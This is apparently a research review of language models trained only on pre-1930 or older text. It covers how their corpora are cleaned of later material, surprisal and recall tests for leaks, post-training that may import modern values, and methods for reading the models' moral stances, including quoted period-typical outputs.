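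Warning signs have to be chosen carefully, because words and dates that seem to come from a later period can appear in older text. Kocur started with a list of modern Polish words and read examples of each in context. He had to drop the words for "tank" and "airfield", which were in print by 1918, and even "Stalin", which appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. Future dates were also unreliable. A loan made in 1908 was to be repaid by 1968, and a comic story of 1905 was set in 1953. He kept "Hitler" on the list and removed all 331 documents that contained it.

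Kocur's rules exclude any document that contains a strong marker such as "Gestapo". Two dates after 1918 are enough to exclude a document only if it also mostly uses a spelling that became standard in 1918. The rules removed about 2.5% of the collected text, including some duplicates. Kocur then read documents of the kinds the rules could miss and found one more leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920.

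Counting the same words again after cleaning shows only that the program deleted what it was programmed to delete. Liu's own markers fell almost to zero, so Liu searched the corpus again for signs that the cleaning rules had not used. This search found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840, one of which mentions the Taiping war of the 1850s and 1860s. It also found that prefaces dated between 1841 and 1850 had passed, because the rules covered the names of reigns only from 1851 onwards. The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus, and Liu has no total for the other kinds of leak.

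### Testing the model's surprisal

Researchers also test the finished model, because inspecting the corpus can't reveal how much leaked material the model absorbed. One test measures surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a piece of text. A description of an event should have higher surprisal if the model wasn't trained on any text about that event.

Luo and colleagues give the model the words "What do you think about the following event:", then a short description and the year. They add up the same penalties as in training for the tokens of the description and the year, but with natural logarithms, so the total, called the negative log-likelihood, is in nats instead of bits. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits, and dividing by the length in bytes allows for longer descriptions:

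surprisal in bits per byte = negative log-likelihood in nats ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

In plain English text, one byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. If a 100-byte description has a total surprisal of 60 nats, that is 60 ÷ (100 × ln 2), or 0.87 bits per byte. A description of the same length with a total of 90 nats has 1.30 bits per byte, which means the model gave it a probability about ten trillion times lower. Measuring surprisal per byte makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

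Levine and colleagues ran this test on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", mainly out of interest in forecasting. Talkie's average surprisal rises after its 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The curve alone doesn't show why the sharpest rise comes so late. Events of the 1930s may have resembled those of the 1920s, or text from the 1930s and 1940s may have leaked into the training data and made events from those years easier to predict.

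Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that the talkie announcement lacks the evidence other researchers would need to reproduce the experiment. The objection is fair, but Luo and colleagues have since found a similar rise using HISTORY-EVENT, a dataset they released. It contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The table gives each base model's average surprisal for events before and after its cutoff.

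| Model | Before cutoff (bits per byte) | After cutoff (bits per byte) | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie-1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |

The vintage models' curves start to climb shortly before their cutoffs and keep climbing afterwards. The curve for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stays roughly flat across the centuries and falls slightly for recent events. This is good evidence that the cutoffs are at least approximately real.

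A high ratio is poor evidence that a model is clean. Luo and colleagues tested the standard base model of GPT-1900, which has almost the highest ratio in the table. But that model "includes some post-1900 data", according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a stricter version. A small amount of later text evidently doesn't prevent a large rise in average surprisal. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio, but this may only mean that it predicts events from every period badly.

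#### Liu's control models

Descriptions of later events also contain more new words and subjects, which can raise surprisal regardless of the model's training data. To reduce this problem, Liu tests on a single work, the annals in a draft history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals narrate events from 1645 to 1911 year by year in much the same official prose. Liu also divides the vintage model's surprisal on each set of passages by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, so passages that are hard for any model to predict count for less.

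For Lüshi-1840, this relative surprisal is 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. When Liu tested four other modern models in its place, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01. But the ratio was also raised, to between 1.09 and 1.20, for some models trained on old Chinese text without an 1840 cutoff, so the comparison with modern models wasn't enough.

Liu therefore trained three smaller models that differed only in their training text. One corpus stopped at 1644 and another at 1840. The third added 34.3 million characters of later material, mostly court records, to the 1840 corpus, making it 2.7% larger. The ratio fell from 1.33 for the 1840 model to 1.16 for the model trained with the later material.

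The two models' surprisal differs by at most 2% in every decade up to the 1810s. In the 1820s, where the added records begin, the 1840 model's surprisal is 7% higher, and from the 1840s on it is 10–20% higher. Liu trained the 1840 model a second time, and the two runs stayed within 3% of each other throughout, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment shows that the test responds when a model was trained on a substantial body of sources about a period, but not that it can detect a few stray books. Liu says that none of the tests would have exposed the leftover material in the Lüshi-1840 corpus. Only a much cruder test caught the contamination in the failed first model. Liu gave that model a list of Qing reign names, ending with the one current in 1840, and its top prediction for the next character was the first character of the following reign's name. In the repaired model,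 the same character ranked 203rd.

### Testing recall

A more direct way to find leaks is to ask the models about events after their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues' test of historical recall includes such questions, along with questions about events before the cutoffs, on which the vintage models did badly. They used a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both to select the test's 1,744 questions and to mark the replies. Under the strict criterion, a reply must give the right year and some correct information that isn't in the question. The relaxed criterion doesn't require the year.

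| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie-1930, chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (1,030 examples) | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (287,860 examples) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
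| GPT-1900, chat | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025, and TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. Some of the relaxed passes may be lucky guesses, since a model can sometimes work out a plausible detail from the description.

TimeCapsuleLLM's results in the last two columns are the cleanest of any model, but they don't show whether later text leaked into its corpus, because on the strict criterion it also failed every question about events before its cutoff. If 100 later events had leaked into each corpus and were covered as fully as the earlier ones, talkie's chat version would get about 34 of them right on the strict criterion, assuming it recalled them at its usual rate. The better TypewriterLM would get about six, and Mr. Chatterbox would probably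 get none. Real leaks usually contain much less text about later events, so even talkie's score of zero is weaker evidence of a clean corpus than it looks.

Talkie's two rows illustrate the same problem. The chat version started as the base model, but it recalls twelve times as many earlier events on the strict criterion, presumably because post-training taught it to answer questions. The base model may hold much the same later facts without producing them when asked. (Post-training can also introduce later knowledge of its own.)

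A model with no later knowledge can still answer a question about the future fluently. When Kocur asked his largest model to complete a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the date as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

### Leaks that researchers have found

Talkie's best-known leak came when it was asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the "National Recovery Act", the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. It dated the last two laws to 1935, but Congress passed both in 1933. A model with a 1930 cutoff might have guessed Roosevelt's name, because he was already governor of New York, but it could not have guessed the titles of the laws.

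Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the released model with 13 billion parameters in their caption, but to an earlier version with 7 billion in their main text. They say the released model also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet its chat version scored 0.0% on the strict recall test for later events. In an earlier run of that test, Luo and colleagues saw it correctly date the start of the New Deal to 1933, so a leak may show up in one run and not in the next.

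TypewriterLM's most striking leak concerns an event much further past its cutoff. When asked about the Civil Rights Act, the first version of the model generated a claim that the law of 1964 "abolished segregation in the USA". Luo and colleagues traced this to a probable source in the misdated *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The second version didn't reproduce the answer exactly. The researchers also traced a statement about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. A third leak, about the International Labour Organization, remains unexplained.

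They traced these answers by searching the training corpus, which they have published, so anyone else can do the same. Nobody outside the talkie team can trace that model's answers about Roosevelt this way.

### Leaked values

The passage in the House journal credits Martin Luther King and others in the civil rights movement with the Act of 1964 and the voting and housing laws that followed. A model trained on it learns a later judgement of the movement as well as a date. The recall test could find this document only because it contains a checkable fact. A sermon or advice column from 1955 with no dates, new inventions or famous names would pass every test described so far.

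Surprisal is of little help here, because people can state a new attitude entirely in old words, as in "A wife should keep her own wages." Kocur's results show how much the test depends on vocabulary. In his largest model, "NKWD", the Polish name for Stalin's secret police, has an extremely high surprisal of 8.17 bits per byte. The Polish for "Second World War" has a surprisal of only 0.73, since each of its words was ordinary in 1900.

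A modern-sounding opinion doesn't prove that later text has leaked into the training data. A model trained on text up to 1913 shouldn't know about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but it could have learned to support racial equality from the many books before 1913 that argue for it. This fits Luo and colleagues' explanation that leaked values are hard to detect because someone has to draw out particular responses and judge them.

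A leak that is tiny overall can still matter on one subject. Suppose later text makes up 0.1% of TypewriterLM's 54 billion training tokens, or 54 million tokens. If a topic takes up one token in 100,000 of the old text and one in 1,000 of the later text, there would be about 540,000 old tokens on the topic and 54,000 later ones, so the later text would supply about 9% of the total. These rates are invented. The effect should be strongest on subjects that people rarely discussed in print before the cutoff, which are often the ones where attitudes later changed most.

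A test for leaked values would first need suitable questions, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) offers a starting point. For a study in which people predict talkie's moral verdicts, it selected 12 items from about 420 questions in long-running opinion surveys. Each item had to make sense before 1930, still matter today, call for an evaluation rather than a fact, and avoid openly moral words in the part that participants saw. "Should a schoolmistress give up her post when she marries?" would fit these criteria. The study collected one reference answer per item, which is too few for detecting leaks. A leak test would need many wordings of each question, and it would be better to compare the probabilities the model gives to opposing answers.

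It would also need a measure of how a clean model answers, and Liu's control models suggest a way to get one. A researcher could remove passages that mention later names, dates or events from a set of later texts, then add known amounts of what remains to copies of the best-audited corpus available, say 0.1% in one copy and 1% in another. Training a model on each copy would show how far a given amount of later opinion moves the answers. Training several models on the clean corpus would show how much the answers vary by chance. The comparison should use base models, so that post-training can't cause the difference.

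Liu trained each of the smaller models in about four hours on a single graphics processor, so a first attempt would take little computing time. But models this small may answer moral questions almost at random, in which case the experiment would have to be repeated with models closer in size to TypewriterLM.

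## How is such a model taught to converse without taking on modern values?

A base model usually fails to answer questions, even when its style is convincing. *Mr. Chatterbox (340M)* documents a course project that rebuilt Trip Venturella's Victorian model from British Library books and gave it 25 prompts before any post-training. The model responded to only three of them, and none of its outputs came to a natural end, but 21 of the 25 outputs were in nineteenth-century English. Post-training therefore has to teach the model to answer without changing its style or, ideally, its opinions.

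Modern chat models learn to answer from example conversations written by people or other models. Developers then have people or models rate new replies, and train the model to produce more replies like those that score well. Each of these steps can bring modern judgements into a vintage model, even if its pretraining text contained nothing modern. Levine and colleagues rejected ready-made conversation data for talkie because it would add later knowledge, a modern style and modern expectations of a chat assistant.

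The effect on values can be hard to spot. A modern writer answering an example question about how to dismiss a housemaid in 1900 might get every fact about notice and wages right, but still begin by saying that the maid's feelings matter as much as her employer's. A model trained on enough examples like this would probably make similar remarks about factory hands and colonial subjects, and a check for later facts would not detect them.

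### Conversations written by modern models

The easiest method is to have a modern model write the examples in an old style. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run*, reports that Venturella first tried to avoid this. Plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw supplied too few exchanges, and dialogue extracted from the Victorian books gave poor results. Venturella then had two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, invent the conversations, and this worked.

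The demo page, *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, describes the result as "not a modern AI putting on an accent". That is true of the pretraining, but the model learned to talk from conversations that modern AIs wrote in imitation of Victorian speech. Willison thinks this weakens Venturella's claim that nothing from after 1899 went into the training. When Willison asked how to behave at dinner, the model replied that "one might presume that such trivialities could not engage your attention". We can't tell from the reply alone whether this comes from Victorian novels or from Claude Haiku's imitation of a Victorian gentleman.

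GPT-1900 also learned to converse from replies that a modern model wrote freely, according to Luo and colleagues. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* lists 32,489 training conversations for one version, after an extra filter removed strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". The last phrase most likely means judgements that nobody would have made in 1900. If so, the developer had noticed modern moralising in the synthetic conversations.

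The filter makes sense for this version's purpose as the basis for models that reason about physics, but it would be a bad choice for studying opinion. All the example replies avoid politics, so if the model gives a bland answer about Irish Home Rule, the blandness may well come from the filter and not from the books.

The course project measured how conversational training affects style. It trained its model on conversations that Claude Haiku wrote, then scored several versions of the model on the same 25 prompts.

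| Version | Responds to the prompt | Period style |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 84% |
| Trained on single question-and-answer pairs | 56% | 96% |
| Released version, trained on a cleaned mixture | 76% | 92% |
| With a further "behavioural" stage | 84% | 16% |
| The same stage with the learning rate corrected | 64% | 96% |

The "behavioural" stage made the model the most responsive of the five but nearly erased its period style. Correcting the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, brought the style back but made the model less responsive, so the learning rate matters as well as the content of the examples.

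A model scored the replies, and 25 prompts is a very small sample. The released version's lower responsiveness is a difference of only two replies. The difference in style is 19 replies, which is too large to be chance. The project didn't score opinions, so they may have changed more or less than the style did.

### Talkie: old manuals and a modern judge

Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid modern examples, so they began with old books that have a regular structure, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables. The books included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859 and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* from 1914. Such books are easy to turn into questions and answers. A recipe for plum pudding, for instance, can become the answer to "How do I make a plum pudding?" The team fine-tuned the base model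 on the resulting pairs.

This keeps out modern text but still affects the model's values. Etiquette manuals are written to tell people how to behave, and they have far more weight in this stage than in the original corpus. If a model learns to answer from them, its answers may be more proper, and express more certainty about propriety, than the newspapers and court reports in its pretraining data.

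The team then generated new prompts that asked talkie to summarise documents, supply information and keep up a conversation over several turns. They used these for online direct preference optimisation, in which the model produces different replies to the same prompt, a judge decides which is better, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. "Online" means that the replies come from the current version of the model as it changes, instead of from a fixed collection. A setting called β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point.

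The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It doesn't write any of talkie's replies, but even a slight preference on its part can have a large effect. Suppose there are two kinds of reply and the judge prefers one of them with probability *p*. If training ran all the way to its theoretical end point, the odds of getting that kind of reply would be:

new odds = old odds × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

In an invented example, a model answers with a list 10% of the time before this training, and the judge prefers lists to paragraphs in 60% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, a common choice, training would raise the share of lists to 86%. Real training usually stops before that point, but the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie was still "speaking in listicles" after this stage.

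Levine and colleagues admit that this kind of feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". Their example is lists, which are easy to notice. A preference for replies that give both sides of a question would work in the same way but be harder to notice, because it would change what talkie writes about divorce or empire without adding any modern words. The paper reports no measurements of changed opinions.

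On prompts kept out of training, talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave those ratings too, so part of the rise may reflect what that model tends to rate highly. Ratings from people or an unrelated model would be better evidence.

To correct remaining faults, the team generated conversations between talkie and a stronger modern model, Claude Opus 4.6, discarded the worse ones and fine-tuned talkie on the rest. Levine and colleagues say the chat version was made without "modern chat transcripts", but that is true only of transcripts that already existed, because Claude wrote one side of each new conversation. Willison concludes that the chat model "isn't entirely pure", though he thinks the base model is.

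### TypewriterLM: answers made only of old words

Luo and colleagues took the answers in their examples from documents published before 1913 and checked them against a rule they call lexical grounding. They argue that a modern model's choice of words will still be modern even if modern facts are removed from the examples or the model is told to write in an old style.

Let *V(p)* be the set of words in a source passage *p*, and let *A* be a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou", pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. If *W(y)* is the set of words in a proposed answer *y*, a program accepts the answer only if

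*W(y)* ⊆ *V(p)* ∪ *A*

Every word in the answer must come from the passage or the list, and any number must appear in the passage. The program allows some grammatical variation and repairs transcription errors, such as a word the OCR split at the end of a line.

The rule applies, for example, to this invented passage from a household manual: "A prudent wife does not conceal her expenses from her husband, but shows him the account every Saturday."

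| Proposed answer | Words outside the passage and the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She should show him the account every Saturday. | None | Accepted |
| She should be open about money and build trust with her husband. | open, money, build, trust | Rejected |
| A prudent wife does conceal her expenses from her husband. | None | Accepted |

The rejected answer sounds like a modern advice column, but all four of the offending words were common long before 1913. A filter that looked only for modern vocabulary would have accepted it, so lexical grounding is an improvement. The last answer reverses the manual's advice by dropping "not", and the rule can't detect this because it checks only the words, not what they assert. Answers that stay very close to the passage are unlikely to make this error, but the rule alone doesn't prevent it.

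#### The two training sets

The smaller set follows the "less is more" approach of an earlier project, LIMA, which fine-tuned a modern model on a small number of carefully chosen examples. A language model ranked the candidate answers by quality and whether they made sense on their own, and Luo and colleagues kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each answer, and people checked whether the questions were historically coherent and free of later knowledge.

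The team added 30 longer dialogues, bringing the total to 1,030 examples. Half come from catechisms and from writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The rest come from debates in the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864, with the model's side copied word for word from the speeches. These speeches are too old to carry modern values, but they predate the model's cutoff by half a century, and Members of Parliament were a narrow group of men.

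For the larger set, the team trained a copy of the TypewriterLM base model on the 1,000 pairs in reverse, teaching it to write a question for a given answer. They ran it on a large collection of answers that had passed the lexical test, then used a language model to remove pairs that didn't make sense, which left 287,860. The base model had been trained only on old text, but the copy that wrote these questions had learned what a question should look like from Claude Opus.

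Fine-tuning on either set adjusted only 5.6% of the parameters, consisting of some newly added ones and the model's own tables for converting tokens to numbers and back. The version trained on the smaller set can sound like an old reference book. When asked what "coach" means, it described "a covered vehicle for the conveyance of passengers", with two wheels and two horses.

#### Results

Luo and colleagues tested how much the restriction reduces the quality of replies by comparing both versions with GPT-1900, which was trained on example answers that a modern model wrote without that restriction. They used the 376 of AlpacaEval's 805 standard requests that a model without modern knowledge could reasonably answer. GPT-4o-mini picked the better reply in each pair. The version of TypewriterLM trained on 1,030 examples won 46.5% of the comparisons, and the one trained on 287,860 won 42.0%.

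With 376 requests, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the result for the version trained on the smaller set is consistent with a tie. The version trained on the larger set clearly lost. TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and did better on the science and common-sense tests before post-training, so a tie suggests that its restricted answers put it at some disadvantage. However, a modern judge may prefer replies that sound more modern, which would favour GPT-1900.

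IFEval avoids some of this problem by using instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. On the 263 prompts suitable for old models, neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900. The version trained on the larger set was significantly worse than talkie on only one of four measures, while the version trained on the smaller set was worse on all four. None of these models follows such instructions well. Counted strictly, GPT-1900 followed about 15% of the individual instructions and talkie about 23%.

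Luo and colleagues kept the first set small partly to limit how far the model would drift from the language of its pretraining, but their surprisal figures cast doubt on whether that worked. On descriptions of events before 1913, the base model averages 1.235 bits per byte. The version trained on 287,860 examples is almost the same, at 1.227, but the version trained on 1,030 examples rises to 1.958. One likely reason is that it went through its examples 15 times, while the other version saw each example once. The descriptions come from Wikipedia, so this is only a rough measure of drift, and it doesn't measure opinions.

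### The modern influence that remains

All four projects used modern models somewhere in post-training, though in different roles.

| Model | Who wrote the questions | Who wrote the answers | Who selected or ranked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini | – |
| GPT-1900 | – | A modern model | The developer's filter, in the "Safe" version |
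| talkie | Partly Claude Opus 4.6 | Old manuals, then talkie | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | Mostly Claude Opus | Old texts | A language model; people checked the questions |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | TypewriterLM, after training on Claude Opus's questions | Old texts | A language model |

TypewriterLM's method is the strictest, because no modern model could freely choose the words of an answer. But selection can change the balance of opinion even when every sentence is genuine. Suppose the old texts contain 1,000 usable passages on women's education, 700 hostile and 300 favourable. If the ranking model scores 10% of the hostile passages and 20% of the favourable ones highly, perhaps because the hostile ones are ruder, the training set gets 70 hostile answers and 60 favourable ones. The favourable share rises from 30% of the passages to 46% of the training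 examples, even though every example passes the lexical test.

The wording of the questions can also affect which values the model learns. "Why should girls learn Latin?" and "Is it wise to teach girls Latin?" could both be paired with the same favourable passage, but the first teaches the model to take the benefit for granted. The human reviewers checked for historical coherence and for knowledge from after the period, so they could have approved either question.

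It would help if developers published the rejected candidates along with the ones they kept. Anyone could then compare the opinions in the two groups, which would be much easier than working out the effect of the selection from the finished model.

### Ranke-4B's aim

According to SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich*, a summary of the project's description, the makers of Ranke-4B, the unreleased family with five cutoffs, try to interfere as little as possible with the normative judgements the model acquired in pretraining. The summary calls this "uncontaminated bootstrapping". It is stricter than what forecasters usually need. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), for example, presents chat models trained only on data from before each cutoff, to remove lookahead bias. A modern tone matters a great deal to a historian of attitudes, but not much to a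 forecaster whose model learns no later facts.

Ranke-4B's aim is the right one for research on values, but it is hard to tell whether it has been met, because a base model's judgements depend on the text it is continuing. A fair test would give the base model and the chat version the same moral questions in many contexts and compare the probabilities they assign to opposing answers. This would show whether the chat version's answers are close to the base model's average or have moved towards modern opinion.

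### Could vintage models be their own judges?

As they scale up, Levine and colleagues hope to replace Claude with their own vintage base models as judges, so that all of post-training would suit the period. This would remove the most obvious source of modern preferences, but it has other problems.

A base model doesn't follow instructions, so researchers can't simply ask it to mark a reply out of five. One option is to measure the probability it assigns to each reply given the question, and choose the more probable one. Another is to show it several replies with marks, laid out like a schoolmaster's report, and let it continue the pattern. The first option favours commonplace replies and might even reward typical OCR errors. The second needs someone to write the sample marks, and that person will rely on modern ideas about what makes a good reply, since no book from before 1931 describes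 what a chatbot should do.

Another obstacle to using talkie as the judge is its limited ability. It might be able to judge whether a reply is relevant, since that is easier than writing a good one. It would be less reliable at judging whether a summary is accurate, and a model learns very little from a judge that makes many mistakes. Larger vintage models should do better.

The more serious problem for research on values is that preference optimisation would exaggerate whatever the vintage judge favoured, as it does with a modern judge. Suppose the base model supports and opposes a reform equally often, and a vintage judge prefers the opposing reply in 60% of comparisons. Under the earlier formula, with β at 0.1, the finished model would oppose the reform 98% of the time. It would be far more one-sided than the books it was trained on, even without any modern influence.

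It would be better to keep opinion out of the judging as far as possible. Ordinary programs can check whether a reply ends properly, has the right length or uses a required word. For everything else, developers could compare only replies that argue for the same side. The judge could then reward the clearer of two arguments against women's suffrage, but could not favor a reply for the side it takes. With these limits, even a modern model such as Claude would introduce fewer modern values as the judge.

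Levine and colleagues could also measure how much the judge matters by training two identical copies of talkie with the same prompts and settings, using Claude as the judge for one and a vintage model for the other. If the two finished models' answers to moral questions differed more than answers do between repeated runs with the same judge, the difference would have to come from the judge.

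## What do these models say when asked moral and social questions?

A vintage model can give opposite answers to the same moral question on different runs, because the program picks each token partly at random. A screenshot of one reply shows only that the model can produce that reply. To find out which answer a model tends to give, researchers sample many answers, have the model finish sentences, or compare the probabilities of competing answers, though each of these methods can mislead.

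### How researchers read a stance from a model

In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. At 1.0 the program draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Temperature 0 can give the minority view, even though it looks more reliable because the answer never changes. Suppose a model completes "Divorce is" with "wrong" 30% of the time, "right" 25%, "proper" 25% and "reasonable" 20%. At temperature 0 it would always answer "wrong", although 70% of its answers at temperature 1.0 would approve of divorce.

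Counting answers also involves sampling error. If 20 out of 25 answers disapprove, the model's true rate of disapproval could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. Asking the same question more times would narrow that range, but it would not remove any bias caused by the question's wording.

Sentence completion suits base models. The researcher writes a sentence that stops just before the judgement, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and records how the model finishes it. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues used this method in *Time Machine Experiments*, in which people predict talkie's moral verdicts, and found that small details of wording could spoil the results. talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as if the subject were childbirth, until the team wrote "deliberately end a pregnancy". Sentences about how much the government spends on public relief drew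 words like "large", which describe the amount without judging it. When the team added "because" to get a reason, talkie repeated its verdict, but "The reason is that" worked better.

A model's answer can also depend on how general the sentence is. People who chatted with talkie during the study often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract and then judged particular groups unequal. A researcher who asked only about equality in general would have formed quite a different impression of the model.

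Comparing likelihoods avoids random draws altogether. The researcher gives the model one sentence and two possible endings, and reads off the probability of each. This can detect a lean too slight to show up in 25 samples. The trouble is that an ending can be probable simply because its words are common. One correction is to subtract the model's general preference for one word over the other:

disapproval = ln(*P*(wrong | sentence) ÷ *P*(right | sentence)) − ln(*P*(wrong | neutral) ÷ *P*(right | neutral))

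Here *P*(wrong | sentence) is the probability of "wrong" as the next word after the sentence, and "neutral" stands for a sentence with no particular moral content, such as "What the man did was". Suppose "wrong" is three times as probable as "right" after a sentence about wives who work, and six times as probable after the neutral sentence. The score is then ln 3 − ln 6, or about −0.7. The negative score indicates less disapproval of working wives than of things in general, even though "wrong" is more probable than "right" after both sentences.

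Kocur handled a similar problem when he tested his Polish models for later vocabulary. He measured how much worse each model predicted modern terms than period ones, then compared that gap with a modern model's gap on the same strings to cancel out the difficulty of individual terms. The same design would work for moral verdicts, comparing talkie with its modern twin.

Some results from Yakura and colleagues show why a correction is needed, since phrasing can easily affect likelihood more than the verdict does. They scored the endings that participants wrote by average penalty per token under talkie's base model, where a higher penalty means a lower probability. One ending called spanking "not a good practice", the opposite of the answer the team had chosen to represent talkie, and scored 2.6 nats per token. Another condemned interracial marriage, as talkie's own answer did, but scored 7.3.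 It accidentally repeated the word "is" and used an odd phrase, and both raised the penalty. Likelihood also depends somewhat on meaning, as the average penalty rose from 4.6 to 5.4 when the team paired endings with the wrong sentences.

### Twelve questions for talkie and GPT-5.5

Yakura and colleagues combined repeated sampling with sentence completion to compare talkie with GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Their twelve sentences concern married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, interracial marriage, same-sex relations, employing an openly homosexual teacher, women in high political office, the death penalty, euthanasia, the physical punishment of children, and police permits for guns. Eight come from Gallup polls first run between 1935 and 1969, and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions start in 1972.

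The team sampled 25 answers for each sentence at temperature 1.0. The model first gave a one-word verdict, then the team put that verdict into the sentence and had the model continue with a reason. The team counted the most common side as the model's stance.

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects. talkie's representative answers called both the death penalty and spanking "justifiable". Its answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Even a one-word verdict such as "unsuccessful" can need interpretation. The answer is plainly hostile, but the word is strictly a prediction, and someone could expect such a marriage to fail because of neighbours' disapproval without thinking it wrong.

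Ten out of twelve is a large contrast, and better methods would be unlikely to eliminate it, but it is probably inflated by how the team chose the questions. They ranked the General Social Survey questions by how far opinion had moved between the first and latest surveys, then kept the one with the largest shift in each category. Questions chosen this way will tend to divide an old model from a new one. Questions about theft or cruelty to animals might have shown much more agreement, and the team warns against generalising to moral topics as a whole.

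The team also restricted GPT-5.5's answers more than talkie's. In 94 of its first 300 answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the team limited it to two positions. This makes the models easier to compare, but it hides a real difference between them. It may be that on some subjects talkie takes a side and GPT-5.5 often doesn't.

talkie's own answers split on euthanasia and physical punishment, and the authors describe both as two-sided. A majority of 25 answers is not worth much in such cases. If talkie's true split were 56 to 44, a fresh set of 25 would put the majority on the other side about a quarter of the time.

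The paper also doesn't make clear which version of talkie gave the answers. One appendix says the historical model had no instruction tuning, which is post-training to follow requests. Another refers to the instruction-tuned talkie that participants used. The Hugging Face page for talkie lists the two as separate releases. Both statements could be true if the base model completed the sentences and the chat version handled the conversations, but the paper doesn't explain this. The difference matters because the chat version was trained using etiquette manuals and Claude's ratings, either of which may have influenced its judgments on married women or spanking.

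#### Agreement with early polls

To check whether talkie's stances fit the period, Yakura and colleagues compared them with the majority in the original Gallup polls. talkie agreed with the majority on five of the eight questions. Coin tosses would do at least as well 36% of the time (93 of 256 equally likely outcomes). Without the abortion question, which the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, talkie agreed on five of seven, and coin tosses would do at least as well 23% of the time.

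The paper gives no comparable figure for GPT-5.5, but its results limit what that figure could be. GPT-5.5 and talkie agreed on only two of the twelve subjects, so they agreed on at most two of these eight. GPT-5.5 must therefore have matched the polls on between one and five questions, so it may have fitted early American opinion just as well as talkie did.

These results don't show that talkie is a bad guide to its period. Eight questions are too few to say much either way, since a model that matched public opinion 80% of the time would still match on five or fewer of the eight in about 20% of tests. The polls are also later than talkie's cutoff, in some cases by decades, because Gallup only began asking these questions in 1935. They sampled the American public, while talkie was trained on text published in America and Britain over a much longer period. A mismatch could mean that the model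 is wrong, that opinion changed after 1930, or that published writers and the public disagreed. The authors treat agreement with the polls as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test of whether it matches the opinion of its time.

A better test would compare percentages instead of majorities. If 80% of people opposed something in 1936, the current method counts a model as a match whether 55% or 95% of its answers are opposed, though neither figure is very close.

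### Does talking to talkie change people's view of the past?

Yakura and colleagues collected these answers for an experiment on living people. Many people believe their society has become less moral. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert call this belief the illusion of moral decline, because how moral people rate their contemporaries has stayed about the same across decades of surveys.

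The experiment had 240 participants from the United States and Britain. After registering its plan, the team randomly assigned 121 of them to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, about 20 years ago and about 100 years ago. They then learned what sort of model they had been given and asked it three questions. In the main task, they predicted how the model would complete four of the twelve sentences, with up to three attempts at each and a score after every attempt. After a free conversation with the model, they repeated the ratings. Half the participants finished within 22 minutes.

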